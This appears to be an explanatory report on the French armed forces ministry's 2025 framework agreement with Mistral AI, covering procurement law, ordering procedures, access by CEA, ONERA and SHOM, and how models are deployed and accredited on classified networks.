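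How much of Mistral's work AMIAD could take over depends on the task. Its engineers could easily keep an existing model running, provided that the agency had the weights and the right to use them. They could probably also fine-tune the model on new military data, since this needs far less computing than the original training. AMIAD could therefore protect the ministry for some time if Mistral's support suddenly stopped.

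Retraining a large model is much harder. Rondepierre said that to retrain one for defence in a more or less reasonable time, he would need the whole of the computer he then had, and every other project would have to wait. The ministry has since gained Asgard, a newer machine, which should help, but he also warned that it would be obsolete within a few years. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral AI needed tens of megawatts to train its models and had the largest computing cluster in France.

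Mistral AI also has far more staff than AMIAD, even if the agency has reached its target of 300 experts. The company had about 1,000 employees in May 2026, and its business is making and selling AI. The two compete for some of the same people. Rondepierre said Mistral AI employed engineers who had come from bigger technology companies, and he hoped to attract similar people to AMIAD.

AMIAD could keep running and adapting Mistral AI's existing models, but it probably could not replace the company as a source of new ones. That ability would still let the ministry refuse a bad offer and take its time finding another supplier.

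The DGA recently showed that the ministry is willing to take work back from contractors. *DGA : Patrick Pailloux reprend la main sur le pilotage des risques nucléaires* (La Lettre, October 2026) reported that Patrick Pailloux, the head of the DGA, had ended a framework agreement with the arms companies Thales and KNDS, which had been managing studies on protection against nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats. The project had been moving slowly, and Pailloux wanted to run it in-house. Managing studies mostly takes qualified staff, but doing the same with language models would also require the computers.

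### Making suppliers easier to replace

The DGA is now trying another way to reduce dependence. Pailloux is behind its review of contract clauses in favour of open systems, according to La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026). In an open system, the manufacturer provides documented connections that other companies' software can use. If a ship's information system has them, the ministry can replace an AI model without asking the shipbuilder to redesign the system.

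Rondepierre said in January 2025 that putting AI into a submarine or an aircraft required three parties to talk to one another: the new AI companies, the big manufacturers that hold the complex systems, and the State. He said the ministry would have to write its requirements differently and buy different things.

The DGA could change its existing model clauses for defence and security contracts, which are collected with commentary in the *Recueil commenté de clauses contractuelles-types MDS* (2024). If the review leads to new model clauses, the DGA could use them in many contracts without negotiating them separately each time. They would mainly affect manufacturers of weapons and information systems, and would not by themselves change Mistral AI's existing agreement. Ships and aircraft stay in service for decades, so older systems may remain closed for a long time.

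Open systems help only if there is another good model to use in them. No other company has publicly announced a comparable contract to supply general-purpose language models across the ministry. AMIAD can use open models from other developers without such a contract. Rondepierre's concern about losing access to them suggests that it does, but the ministry has not published a list of the models it uses.

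The ministry has other AI suppliers, but they do different work. Airbus has a DGA contract to build AI components into existing systems. Arcadia, a French programme for military command and control, involves Thales, the engine maker Safran and Mistral AI itself. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported in October that Arcadia had failed to win European funding because it seemed too French for now. More foreign partners might bring in other model makers, but there is no sign of that yet.

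The ministry's suppliers may also be less varied than they seem. Airbus now cooperates with Mistral AI on cybersecurity, one of the areas covered by Airbus's contract with the DGA. Neither company has announced that Airbus will use Mistral AI's models for that contract. If it did, the ministry would depend on Mistral AI both directly and through Airbus.

The rest of the French State has been moving in the same direction. The Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) arranges a trial of Mistral AI's Mistral Medium model with the State's interministerial digital directorate. In June, Imperatrice (2026) reported in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* that the government was barring State employees from using tools such as ChatGPT and requiring them to use a French model instead. Ministries could press Mistral AI harder on price if they negotiated together, but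 their choices give the armed forces little experience of other suppliers to draw on if the company fails to meet their needs.

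## How does the framework agreement turn into orders?

Under the agreement, the ministry has to place an order each time one of its services needs licences, a new model or help from Mistral's engineers. French law limits who may place such orders, for how long and up to what total. Applying those limits here involves some guesswork because the ministry has not said which part of the procurement code governs the agreement.

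### The defence book of the procurement code

Book III of the French public procurement code, the *code de la commande publique*, deals with defence and security contracts. French Business Law's *Article R2362-1 of the French Public procurement code* gives the book's rules on framework agreements in English. The book covers weapons, services with a military purpose and work that involves classified information. French Business Law lists computer services among the types of service concerned.

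Book III most likely governs the Mistral AI agreement, because the ministry wants the company's models to process military data, some of which is bound to be secret. AMIAD also seems to work under these rules regularly. Its job advertisement for a buyer, Civils de la Défense's *Acheteur marchés publics F/H*, requires candidates to have mastered Book III.

Alternatively, the ministry can buy everyday office software under the ordinary rules, like any other government department. It can also use Book V of the code for contracts exempt from most competition rules, some of them for security reasons. The DGA wrote its model clauses for both Book III and Book V, so an AMIAD lawyer could have drawn on them under either book.

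### Two kinds of order

The buyer issues purchase orders (*bons de commande*) when a framework agreement contains all the terms, and signs follow-on contracts (*marchés subséquents*) to settle any terms the agreement leaves open.

| | Purchase order | Follow-on contract |
|---|---|---|
| Terms in the framework agreement | Complete | Partly open |
| What the buyer settles later | Which listed items, how many and when | The missing terms, plus minor changes to the existing ones |
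| Likely use with Mistral AI | Licences, or days of an engineer's time at a listed price | Fine-tuning whose scale nobody could know in advance |

A purchase order cannot add to or change the agreement, so AMIAD could not use one to buy something that is not on the price list.

A buyer can also combine several forms in one contract. TED's *Fourniture d'un système de communication pour le combattant débarqué et prestations associées*, a 2026 notice in the European Union's online register of tenders, describes a single-supplier contract to supply radios for soldiers on foot. The contract has a fixed-price part, with firm and optional stages, and a separate part for purchase orders. A mixed contract would suit Mistral AI too, since it sells both standard products and custom work.

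Fixed terms are awkward for products that change every few months. If the agreement listed only the models on sale in December 2025, it would already be out of date. The DGA's clauses for spare parts suggest an alternative, since prices there can follow the supplier's catalogue, less an agreed discount. A similar clause would let AMIAD order new models without renegotiating, but it would protect the ministry less against price rises than a fixed price list would.

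AMIAD's director can sign defence contracts, but he need not sign every order. Ministère des Armées' *Décision n° 2025_D_1183* (2025) shows how the head of another of the ministry's purchasing offices, in Paris, named officials who could sign for him. It treats signing contracts, including follow-on contracts, separately from signing the documents that carry them out. AMIAD may well have a similar list. According to the job advertisement, the agency's buyers place orders on contracts that serve the whole ministry, so they may handle the Mistral AI orders too.

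### How long the ministry can order

The agreement took effect on notification on 16 December 2025, but this did not necessarily commit the ministry to buying anything. French law allows a framework agreement to include a minimum amount, which the buyer must then order, but does not require one. Without a minimum, the ministry could let the agreement expire without ordering anything, though that would be strange after such a public announcement. The award alone therefore does not show how much money Mistral AI has received.

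Framework agreements for defence and security may in principle last up to seven years, according to a legal commentary by Le Fustec (2021). The limit for most other public buyers is four years. These limits are meant to make buyers reopen competition from time to time and to prevent suppliers from becoming dominant. EU defence procurement law allows a longer term in exceptional cases, taking into account how long the equipment will last and how hard it would be to change supplier.

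The three years that Army Recognition reported would be legal under either limit, so the duration doesn't show which book applies. It is also short by the ministry's standards. Another defence IT framework agreement, listed in the official French bulletin of public contracts (BOAMP, 2026), runs for five years and has an estimated value of about €3 million. It began on 12 December 2025, four days before the Mistral AI agreement took effect. A shorter contract is sensible for a technology that changes as fast as language models.

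The ministry can place orders only while the agreement is valid, although the work may continue afterwards. Under French Business Law's *Article R2162-5 of the French Public procurement code*, a buyer may not make an order last so long that it avoids the duty to reopen competition. If the agreement ends in December 2028, a one-year licence ordered that November should be acceptable, but a ten-year licence would look like a way of extending the agreement.

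### The ceiling

French framework agreements have had to state a maximum amount since 1 January 2022 because of a June 2021 ruling by the EU Court of Justice (case C-23/20). Simonsen & Weel, a competing supplier, had challenged a framework agreement for tube-feeding equipment that two Danish regions awarded without giving an estimated value or a maximum in the contract notice. The court ruled that the buyer must state a maximum quantity or value in the notice or the tender documents, and that the agreement has no further effect once orders reach it. Without a maximum, a buyer could advertise a small contract and then use it for very large purchases, which would be unfair to companies that had decided not to bid.

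The French government responded within about two months. Vigo Avocats' *Newsletter droit public septembre 2021* (2021) explains that a decree of 23 August 2021 abolished framework agreements without a maximum. Buyers can now set both a minimum and a maximum, or a maximum alone.

The French rules on this had changed several times. A second commentary by Le Fustec (2021) notes that, before 2006, the maximum could normally be no more than four times the minimum. A ministry that wanted to be able to order €40 million of software had to commit to buying at least €10 million. Between 2006 and 2021 both amounts were optional. Bonnard (2021) explains that if the buyer left out the maximum, the code presumed that the contract was large enough to require a full formal procedure.

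Since the old ratio no longer applies, a buyer loses nothing by setting a high ceiling, so the ceiling is a poor guide to what it plans to spend. Estimates are also a poor guide. In a 2026 notice on TED for software to manage test equipment on aircraft, the DGA gave an estimate for the whole framework agreement and added that the estimate did not commit the State.

The Danish ruling interpreted the EU's ordinary procurement directive, but defence contracts have their own. This hardly matters for Book III in France, because the code applies the same article on ceilings to defence contracts. The DGA also cites the ruling in its model clauses and tells its buyers that a maximum is compulsory.

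The DGA's template still offers a clause for an agreement with neither a minimum nor a maximum. The clause may be a leftover, since the DGA removed a similar one elsewhere in the same edition, or it may be meant for contracts under Book V, which are outside the rule that the decree changed. The Mistral AI agreement must therefore have a maximum if it comes under Book III, and very probably has one in any case.

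### Who may order

A contract the State signs can serve the armed services and the ministry's directorates without naming each one. The CEA, ONERA and SHOM are separate legal persons, so they can place orders only if the agreement covered them from the start.

The leading case, Coopservice (C-216/17), came from Italy. A public health authority on Lake Garda had signed a nine-year contract for cleaning and waste services, with a clause that allowed other health authorities to join. One in the Valcamonica valley joined in 2015 without holding its own competition. The Italian competition authority and Coopservice, a competing company, objected. In December 2018 the EU Court of Justice accepted that a public body could use a framework agreement it had not signed if the original documents clearly identified that body and stated a total quantity that included what it might order. Referring to the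 body's usual needs was not enough to meet the quantity requirement.

The Court was interpreting a general procurement directive that the EU had already replaced. But the defence directive contains nearly the same restriction on who may use a framework agreement, so the reasoning probably applies there too. Book III also restricts ordering to purchasers that the notice or the invitation to bidders identifies for this purpose. If the buyer issued neither, another document from the award procedure must identify them.

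Even if the ministry gave the contract to Mistral AI without public notice, Book III would still require a document that identifies the permitted buyers. The document would have to be more precise than Marchandon was when he introduced the three affiliated bodies with "such as". EU law allows a buyer to describe a category instead of listing names, provided that anyone can tell who belongs to it. "Public establishments under the supervision of the armed forces minister" might be clear enough, but "other partners of the ministry" would not be.

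A body can also benefit from the agreement without buying through it. For example, AMIAD could order a model for the State and, if the licence permitted, let ONERA's researchers use it. The announcement refers to bodies that can use Mistral AI's products but does not specify whether they can order them.

All buyers' orders probably count towards the same ceiling, so a large purchase by the CEA could leave less for the army. The ministry could have prevented this by giving each buyer its own share, but it has not said whether it did.

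### Was there a competition?

It is not known whether any other company had a chance to bid. No notice for the agreement has been found in BOAMP or TED, but that is only weak evidence that none was published, since searches can miss notices and the title might not mention Mistral AI.

Book III, as translated by French Business Law, provides three routes to a contract: a direct award without advertising or competition, a simplified procedure, and a formal one. The contract's value normally determines whether the simplified or formal procedure applies. In 2025 the threshold for defence supplies and services was €443,000, which a contract for the whole ministry would almost certainly exceed. The ministry therefore either held a formal competition or had a legal reason not to. Valid reasons under the code include particular urgency, a failed earlier procedure, or a subject that makes competition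 impossible or pointless.

The ministry can evidently make a direct award for military equipment public, along with its ceiling and the reasons for it, since part of the ministry has done so for a much larger award. According to a notice on TED, its aircraft maintenance service gave Airbus Helicopters a framework agreement for spare parts with a ceiling of €201.25 million. The service justified the direct award by saying that the company was the only possible supplier, for technical reasons and because it held exclusive rights.

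The same argument would be harder to make for Mistral AI, because many companies make language models, while only the manufacturer can supply certain helicopter parts. The ministry would have had to start from a narrower need, such as models that it can install on its own machines and that come from a company under French control. Very few suppliers could meet that requirement. A rival company might object that the ministry had written the requirement to fit Mistral AI.

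If the agreement comes under the EU defence directive, the ministry had to send an award notice for publication within 48 days of the award, so by early February 2026. It could withhold details whose release would harm defence interests. The directive doesn't require a further notice for each order, so the public may never learn of individual purchases.

It is also unclear whether the ministry must now buy its language models from Mistral AI. In March 2026 a committee of the Assemblée nationale adopted *Amendement n° CL16* (Lam, 2026), which would add to the code that a framework agreement is not exclusive unless the contract makes it so. The committee's vote did not make this law, and the proposal suggests that the existing position is not obvious. A careful AMIAD lawyer would have specified in the agreement whether it is exclusive.

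### Defence AI as an essential security interest

Armed forces minister Catherine Vautrin designated defence AI an essential security interest on 19 June 2026. The aim was to buy faster, according to the ministry's press release, which is reproduced in full in AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The ministry argued that ordinary procedures rarely combine speed, the latest technology and trusted suppliers. Vautrin wanted to cut some delays from months to weeks, and compared AI's new status with that of nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography.

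The ministry did not name the article of European law on which the exceptional procedures rest. It probably relied on Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a member state to withhold information if disclosure would harm the "essential interests" of its security. The article also allows a state to take measures it considers necessary to protect those interests. The measures must concern the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material, and must not distort competition for products that are not specifically military. Only the legal act behind the designation could confirm that the ministry used this article, and no such act appears to be public.

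A minister cannot exempt a whole technology from procurement law just by calling it essential. The Court of Justice reads Article 346 narrowly and expects a state to show that each exemption is necessary. In 2018 it ruled against Austria (case C-187/16) for awarding the printing of passports and other secure documents directly to one company. The Court accepted that secrecy mattered but found that Austria could have protected it with confidentiality conditions in a competitive tender.

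The ministry's definition of defence AI is also narrow. It covers AI built into systems that allow "the use or suppression of force". Software that guides a drone or identifies targets would qualify, but an assistant that summarises personnel files would not. The minister's remarks were broader, mentioning cybersecurity, intelligence and the conduct of operations. Whether a tool that helps an intelligence officer search reports qualifies could depend on whether AMIAD follows the definition or the minister's remarks.

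The Mistral AI agreement was already six months old at the time of the designation, so the designation cannot have been its legal basis. The ministry could still have invoked Article 346 for this one contract in 2025 without any general designation.

The designation changes little for orders under the existing agreement, because AMIAD can already place them without a new award procedure, which is the main advantage of a framework. It could matter more to Mistral AI's competitors, because AMIAD might now be able to sign a contract within a few weeks if it wanted a second supplier for a military use. The designation could also let the ministry renew the agreement with Mistral AI without a competition, at least for military uses.

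### A hypothetical order

Suppose a naval maintenance service wants to let its technicians search 40,000 technical manuals by asking questions in ordinary French. This example and all its figures are invented. Assume the agreement has a ceiling of €60 million before tax and the ministry has already placed orders worth €21.5 million.

The service first explains its need to AMIAD. The agency can decide that an existing tool is enough, that its own engineers should build the search system around a Mistral AI model, or that the company should supply the whole system. No published rule requires AMIAD to agree to the request. The agreement's subject must also be broad enough to include a search tool, which can only be determined from the contract.

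AMIAD chooses the company's product and draws up an order:

- 600 one-year licences at €250 each, or €150,000;
- 60 days of engineers' time at €1,100 a day, or €66,000.

The total is €216,000. If both items are on the price list, a purchase order is enough. Then the engineers find that the model confuses naval abbreviations and needs fine-tuning, which is not on the price list. AMIAD can go without the fine-tuning, or negotiate it in a follow-on contract if the agreement allows one. If the agreement doesn't, AMIAD would have to amend it or make a separate contract to get the fine-tuning.

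The service decides to manage without it for now, and the order goes ahead. This reduces the amount that can still be ordered under the ceiling from €38.5 million to €38.284 million. That amount is only permission to order, so someone must also have money in this year's budget to pay for the order. AMIAD can pay from its own budget unit or ask the navy to pay, unless the contract or an internal agreement already specifies who pays.

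An annual limit could still block the order. If the agreement allowed €20 million a year and orders since January had reached €19.9 million, AMIAD would have to wait for the next period, even if plenty remained under the overall limit. The DGA's model clauses allow for yearly ceilings as well as a single overall one.

An authorised official signs the order and notifies Mistral AI. Some contracts provide for an advance, payable within 30 days of notification under the DGA's clauses. Small and medium-sized firms can get a higher advance rate, but Mistral AI, with about a thousand employees, is too large to qualify.

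The company installs the tool, and AMIAD's experts test it with 200 questions from real repairs. It finds the right manual for 170 of them, or 85%. Standard terms, such as those in the Ministère de l'Économie's *Arrêté du 30 mars 2021 portant approbation du cahier des clauses administratives* (2021), apply only if a contract refers to them. They allow the buyer to accept a delivery, postpone its decision so that the supplier can make corrections, accept at a reduced price, or reject it. AMIAD's choice depends on what the contract or the order required. If the requirement was 90%, the agency has a strong case for refusing the tool as it stands. If neither set a figure, Mistral AI can reply that language models make mistakes and that this one is working normally.

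A single test may not be enough, because a tool can do well on the first day and badly once hundreds of people use it. The DGA has separate clauses for software that must be shown to work in regular service before the buyer accepts it. With such a clause, AMIAD could let the technicians use the tool for a few weeks before deciding, when it might otherwise have to decide on the 200 questions alone.

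AMIAD finally accepts the tool with a 10% price reduction, and the ministry pays €194,400. The €21,600 it saved becomes available again under the ceiling only if the ceiling applies to the amount paid rather than the amount ordered.

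## How do the armed services, CEA, ONERA and SHOM get access?

The armed forces, directorates and services would normally go through AMIAD, which gathers their needs and manages the agreement for the whole ministry. CEA, ONERA and SHOM are separate public bodies with their own budgets. They could use a service that AMIAD runs or, if the agreement allows it, order from Mistral AI themselves. It is not publicly known which they do, though CEA was using one of the company's models before the agreement.

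### The ministry's own users

According to the Ministère des Armées instruction of September 2024, AMIAD deals with users inside the ministry mostly through product managers. These managers keep in constant touch with the armies, directorates and services, find out what they need and design products with them. They think in terms of product lines, or families of related tools, so a request from one regiment may lead to a tool that several services can use.

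A coordination cell supports the product managers and keeps a map of AI needs and projects across the ministry. With hundreds of use cases, some duplication was almost inevitable. If the navy wanted a tool for searching maintenance manuals and the army already had one, the cell should be the first to notice. It also tracks companies working in defence AI and represents AI within the Agence de l'innovation de défense, the ministry's innovation agency.

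Every three months, AMIAD's head of products and use cases brings the armies, directorates and services together to coordinate their AI projects. The head also runs a ministry-wide AI network on the director's behalf and works with the officers and engineers who plan the forces' future equipment. The instruction does not specify who belongs to the network or whether the quarterly meeting has any decision-making power. Requests that can't wait for the next meeting presumably go to a product manager.

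A service can also write formally to AMIAD. The agency's chief of staff tracks the replies, but the instruction sets no deadline for them and provides no way to appeal. A service that AMIAD turned down would have to complain through its own chain of command. The dispute could then reach the minister's executive committee, where the chief of the defence staff has a seat.

Some of this may have changed since 2024. The instruction gave the project managers their own sub-directorate, but the Ministère des Armées' *Responsable conduite de projet IA et data F/H*, an advertisement for an AMIAD post starting in January 2027, places them in the agency's *cabinet*, its front office. The person hired will also help make the agency's processes and some ministry-wide ones more robust, so the channel apparently still needs improvement.

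### How much freedom the services keep

Rondepierre told deputies in January 2025 that one of his tasks was to equip all the armed services "without cutting into their autonomy", using their own data, according to the Assemblée nationale record. He called the services AMIAD's final clients. The agency would handle problems that concern the whole ministry, such as computing infrastructure, security accreditation and information systems, and the services would bring it especially complex problems. He said he had tried to set up AMIAD without pre-empting their work.

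For the Mistral AI agreement, this could mean that AMIAD supplies a model and somewhere to run it, while the air force or the army medical service builds its own tool on top. This makes sense because a maintenance officer knows better than an engineer in Bruz which answers would be useful. Rondepierre mentioned, though, that some AMIAD engineers had gone to sea on the *Forbin*, a navy frigate.

A service can choose its own uses, but if AMIAD controls the licences and the computers, it also influences which uses get started. Rondepierre described a possible example when he said that AMIAD looked at the cyber defence command's problem as a whole instead of answering its requests one by one. That approach probably produces better tools, but it also lets AMIAD help define the problem.

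The services have other sources of AI. The DGA has its contract with Airbus, and in February 2025 the Ministère des Armées (2025) announced GenIAl.intradef, a generative AI platform for everyday work that had been open to all its civilian and military staff since the start of the year. The data and AI centre of the secretariat-general for administration developed the platform, which may be the chatbot that AMIAD delivered in 2024 or a successor to it. Staff could therefore use a chatbot at work almost a year before the agreement with Mistral AI, without anyone placing an order for them.

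### Why a separate public body is different

An army staff and AMIAD are both part of the State, so AMIAD can order licences for the army without a contract between the two. The minister can settle any disagreement by telling both what to do.

CEA, ONERA and SHOM have their own managers and boards, and they sign contracts in their own names. Their supervising ministers can influence their strategy and funding but do not run them from day to day, and AMIAD has no authority over them. To provide one of them with a tool, AMIAD would normally need a written agreement setting out who paid, who protected the data and who was responsible if something went wrong. A body that found AMIAD's service too slow could use its own budget to buy a tool elsewhere.

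| | Legal form | Supervising ministries | Defence work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | Public research body with industrial and commercial status | Armed forces, energy, research and industry | Nuclear warheads, and reactors for submarines and the aircraft carrier |
| ONERA | Public body with industrial and commercial status | Armed forces | Research and testing for aircraft, missiles and space systems |
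| SHOM | Public administrative body | Armed forces | Charts and ocean data for the navy |

A public body with industrial and commercial status is run more like a company and employs most of its staff under private law, while an administrative body is closer to a government department. SHOM was part of the navy until 2007, and its full name still includes *de la marine*. SHOM may therefore find it easier to deal with AMIAD than CEA does.

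Army Recognition describes CEA, ONERA and SHOM as under the armed forces ministry's authority. That is fair for ONERA and SHOM, but CEA also answers to other ministries, which have little interest in how the armed forces organise their AI.

The instruction sets up a channel for the armed forces, directorates and services. ONERA and SHOM do not appear in the text, and CEA appears only as a research partner whose scientists AMIAD may host in mixed teams. The instruction does not entitle the three bodies to attend AMIAD's quarterly meeting, though AMIAD can invite them. The project manager AMIAD is now hiring will coordinate public organisations as well as the ministry's own.

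CEA could also get access through joint research. Under the instruction, AMIAD's research centre can support outside laboratories with operational data, computing time and money. A CEA team working on a joint project could try a Mistral AI model on AMIAD's machines without CEA ordering anything. This would be useful for a few dozen researchers, but it would not provide an assistant for all CEA staff.

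### CEA already had a Mistral model

CEA has about 20,000 employees and began testing generative AI in November 2023, six months before AMIAD existed. An apprenticeship advertisement from CEA describes how it went about this. Staff first held brainstorming sessions to find possible uses. A nationwide trial followed, which produced a first platform with tools for text, images and code. CEA then moved on to an official platform for the whole organisation, built on three main components:

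- large language models "such as Mistral Large";
- vLLM, a program that runs such models efficiently on a server;
- Open WebUI, which gives users a chat page in their browser.

The apprentice would help feed CEA's documents to the model along with each question, so that it could answer from them. This does not change the model and is usually much cheaper than fine-tuning.

The advertisement was online by May 2025, at least seven months before the ministry notified the agreement, so CEA did not need AMIAD to start working with Mistral AI's technology. It may not have had to buy anything either, because the company had published the weights of Mistral Large 2 in 2024 for research and other non-commercial use. The company also sold licences for commercial use, and the advertisement does not specify the version or the licence.

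By March 2026, CEA had drafted a charter on generative AI for its staff (CEA, 2026). It covers two internal services: Maïa, for unclassified data, and Scott.ia, which the military applications division (DAM) uses for classified data. Maïa is probably the platform from the advertisement under a new name. The draft does not identify which models either service uses, nor does it mention AMIAD or the agreement.

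Staff may also use public chatbots on the internet, but only with public information. The draft recommends French or European tools, but it puts Mistral AI's Le Chat in the same category as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. CEA is mainly concerned with who runs the machine, so a French supplier is not enough to make a service safe for internal documents.

CEA also has the staff and computers to do a lot of AI work itself. According to *Alternance*, another CEA apprenticeship advertisement, CEA's high-performance computing teams design and run some of the world's most powerful machines, which its own researchers, other institutes and partner companies use for simulation and AI. The nuclear research centre at Marcoule, in southern France, has its own generative AI platform, according to CEA's *Alternant Ingénieur système HPC et IA H/F*. In January 2026, the digital technology institute CEA-List (2026)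 launched four large programmes, including one on coordinating AI agents and one on a decentralised platform for training specialised language models.

An organisation like CEA needs the agreement less than an army staff does, because it can already run and adapt a model. The agreement could still give CEA a licence for models whose weights Mistral AI does not publish, help from the company's engineers, and perhaps a better price.

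### Does the agreement cover all of CEA?

CEA's military division, DAM, designs and maintains France's nuclear warheads, and the armed forces ministry pays for most of its work. The civilian side studies subjects such as medicine, electronics, climate and power station reactors. The ministry's announcement mentions CEA without specifying either side.

DAM is a division of CEA and has no separate legal personality. If the contract simply lists CEA as a beneficiary, both its military and civilian sides can probably use it. The ministry could have limited this by naming DAM alone, or by defining the subject of the agreement as defence work. In the second case, a CEA laboratory in Grenoble would have to buy an assistant for its solar panel research some other way.

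If only DAM had access, some of CEA's defence work would be left out. CEA-List is on the civilian side, but its *Thales and CEA partner on trusted generative AI for defence and security* describes a three-year renewable partnership with the arms company on models that handle text, images, sound and electromagnetic signals. Such work has a better claim to a defence contract than DAM's accounting does. Limiting access by purpose would fit CEA's work better, although someone would have to decide the borderline cases.

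It is also unclear how much DAM would want from an outside supplier. Rondepierre ruled out relying on one for nuclear deterrence, but he was speaking of AI for deterrence itself, and DAM's engineers also have routine needs, such as summarising long reports. Scott.ia already exists for classified documents. A Mistral AI model could run inside it on DAM's own network without the company seeing the data, but CEA has not disclosed whether one does.

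### ONERA and SHOM

ONERA has considerable AI expertise too, most of it outside office chatbots. Its AI laboratory, AILab, has over a hundred engineers and researchers from seven departments, who work on perception, decision-making, autonomous systems and physical models, among other subjects, according to ONERA. Some of ONERA's AI is already in daily use. Its SINAPS software, which helps air traffic controllers make decisions, is used at all five control centres in mainland France, according to ONERA's annual report for 2024. In July 2025 AILab and the computer science institute Inria held a day of talks in Dijon on AI for defence, according to ONERA's *Actualités* (2025).

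This expertise would help ONERA judge a language model and connect it to its own programs, but ONERA still needs the model itself. An aerodynamics researcher searching thirty years of test reports, for example, needs one that reads French well. Training such a model from scratch would be a poor use of a hundred specialists.

SHOM's AI capacity is less clear. It is by far the smallest of the three, with a few hundred employees, and is the least likely to want its own team to install and maintain language models.

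Army Recognition suggests that ONERA can use the tools for aeronautical and defence research, SHOM for processing hydrographic and geospatial data, and CEA for large scientific workloads. The article infers these uses from what each body does and cites no project, order or official to support them.

The suggestion for SHOM is also the least convincing technically, because depth soundings, currents and water temperatures are mostly numbers, which specialised software generally handles better than a language model. But SHOM also publishes sailing directions, long written descriptions of coasts and harbours that need constant correction. A language model could compare a new notice with the existing text and propose a change. A hydrographer would have to check every proposal, because an error about a sandbank can run a ship aground.

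It is not known whether ONERA or SHOM uses Mistral AI's models, or whether any of the three bodies has ordered under the agreement. Mistral AI names only AMIAD on its page about defence research, and none of the uses that Thierry listed in October 2026 belongs to CEA, ONERA or SHOM. These omissions are weak evidence that the three bodies have not used the agreement, because a research body has no particular reason to announce that it has bought software licences.

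### A shared service or a direct order

The three bodies could get access in two main ways. AMIAD could run Mistral AI's models as a shared service and give accounts to their staff, or each body could place its own orders and install the software itself, if the agreement lets it order.

Other French public bodies have tried various arrangements with Mistral AI. The Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution, made a joint purchase for 19 subsidiaries, with 40,000 licences at first and up to 100,000 later (Torregano, 2026, *CDC Partners with Mistral AI*). CNRS, the national research centre, has its own Mistral AI assistant, Emmy, according to ISM2's *CNRS Launches a Secure Generative AI Tool with Mistral AI*.

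Amue's *MISTRAL ESR* (2026), a briefing by the agency that provides shared services to French universities, presents a trial of Le Chat and the Mistral Medium 3.1 model, with a framework agreement to follow. The briefing's agenda included quotes, purchase orders and invoices, so the universities seem to share the agreement's terms but place their own orders. Defence could easily work the same way, with AMIAD in Amue's place.

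A body can get the common price by ordering directly under the agreement, without AMIAD running the software for it. The ministry would probably gain little bargaining power from including CEA, whose 20,000 employees would add less than 8% to the ministry's workforce of more than 260,000. SHOM would gain much more from buying jointly, because it would be a very small customer on its own.

A shared service makes more difference to quality and security. AMIAD could test each new version once and fix problems for everyone. If each body installed its own copy, CEA might be using a new model while SHOM was still on the previous year's, and three teams would repeat many of the same tests. But a version that suits 260,000 soldiers and civil servants may be a poor choice for ONERA's researchers, who might prefer a model that is better at programming, even if it is worse at writing letters.

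The main risk of a shared service is that users will have to wait, because AMIAD's small team of experts has plenty of work besides looking after Mistral AI's software. Rondepierre's final clients are the armed services, so if the navy needed help before a deployment and ONERA wanted a new feature for its archive, ONERA would rightly have to wait. The faster purchasing that the ministry promised in June 2026 would not help much, because it does not free up engineers.

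CEA's draft charter is a more specific obstacle. It requires staff to process non-public work information only on CEA's internal services, and outside organisations need CEA's permission to distribute even ordinary internal documents. A service on AMIAD's machines would not be internal to CEA, so unless CEA made an exception, its staff could use the service only for public information, which they can already put into Le Chat.

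Ordering directly avoids that problem and lets a body work at its own pace. It also means paying for servers, people to maintain them and a buyer who understands the contract. CEA already has all of these. For SHOM, a small team could easily cost more than the licences.

Neither a shared service nor self-hosting is documented for CEA, ONERA or SHOM under this agreement. The ministry's shared service for its own staff, GenIAl.intradef, predates the agreement, and the announcement does not name Mistral AI as the supplier of its model. CEA runs a Mistral model on its own platform, but that platform also predates the agreement.

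Access will most likely take more than one form. CEA has good reasons to order for itself and run the software on its own machines, while SHOM would probably do better with a service from AMIAD. ONERA could do either, depending on how much its researchers want to modify the models. Under this arrangement, AMIAD would know in detail how SHOM used the tools, but might know little about CEA's use beyond the size of its orders, unless the agreement requires CEA to report more.

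## Where do the models run, and how does AMIAD check them?

Mistral AI has promised to deploy its products on French infrastructure, and the ministry has machines that can run them, including the classified supercomputer Asgard. Neither party has said publicly which model runs on which machine. AMIAD's director says AMIAD audits the outside AI tools it uses, but the agency does not appear to have published a test method or any results.

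### From the company's files to a user's screen

A language model consists of very large files of weights and a much smaller program that uses them to compute answers. Anyone who has the files, the program and enough computing power can run the model without contacting the company that made it. The ministry has not published its procedure, but the main steps follow from the technology and from French secrecy practice.

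If the network has no internet link, staff can bring the model files in on a checked drive or through a gateway that lets data travel in only one direction. They then compare a digital fingerprint of the files with the one the supplier provides. A match shows that nobody altered the files on the way, but it would not reveal a flaw already present when they left the company. Some older formats for weights are also a risk because they can run hidden commands when a program opens them.

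Engineers then install the model on a network, and the network's classification determines who can use the model. France has two levels of classified information, *secret* and *très secret*, and a lower marking, *diffusion restreinte*, for sensitive information that is not classified. An employee cannot query a model on a secret network from an ordinary office computer. To offer the same model on both the office network and the secret one, the ministry needs two copies on separate machines.

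The system needs security accreditation before anyone uses it with real data. The responsible official examines the risks and the protective measures, then formally accepts the remaining risks, normally for a limited period. The decision covers the model as well as the servers, the network and how people run them, so connecting the model to a new archive may require another review. AMIAD handles accreditation as a ministry-wide issue, but its director does not necessarily sign the decisions himself.

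The agency has security experts for this work. Under the Ministère des Armées instruction of 2024, they also lead changes to security processes across the ministry so that the processes properly account for AI.

Once the system is open, users need accounts that match their clearance and their need to know. The system should also log who asked what, so that security staff can trace a leak. On a secret network, the logs may contain secret information, and Mistral AI cannot inspect them as freely as it could on its own servers. If the model gives strange answers, the ministry has to reproduce the fault with harmless text or bring in a company engineer with the right clearance.

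A model on an isolated network does not change until someone replaces it, so test results stay valid as long as its settings also stay the same. But each new version has to go through the transfer and the checks again, so users may wait months for improvements that Mistral's other customers already have.

### How much memory a model needs

Language models usually run on graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once, and a model's weights have to fit in the chips' memory. Mistral Large 3, for example, has 675 billion parameters, or weights. Mistral AI released it with open weights on 2 December 2025, two weeks before the notification of the agreement, but the ministry has not said that it uses this model.

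The memory needed to store a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes. At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so 675 billion parameters need 1,350 gigabytes (GB). Engineers can save space by rounding the parameters so that each takes fewer bytes.

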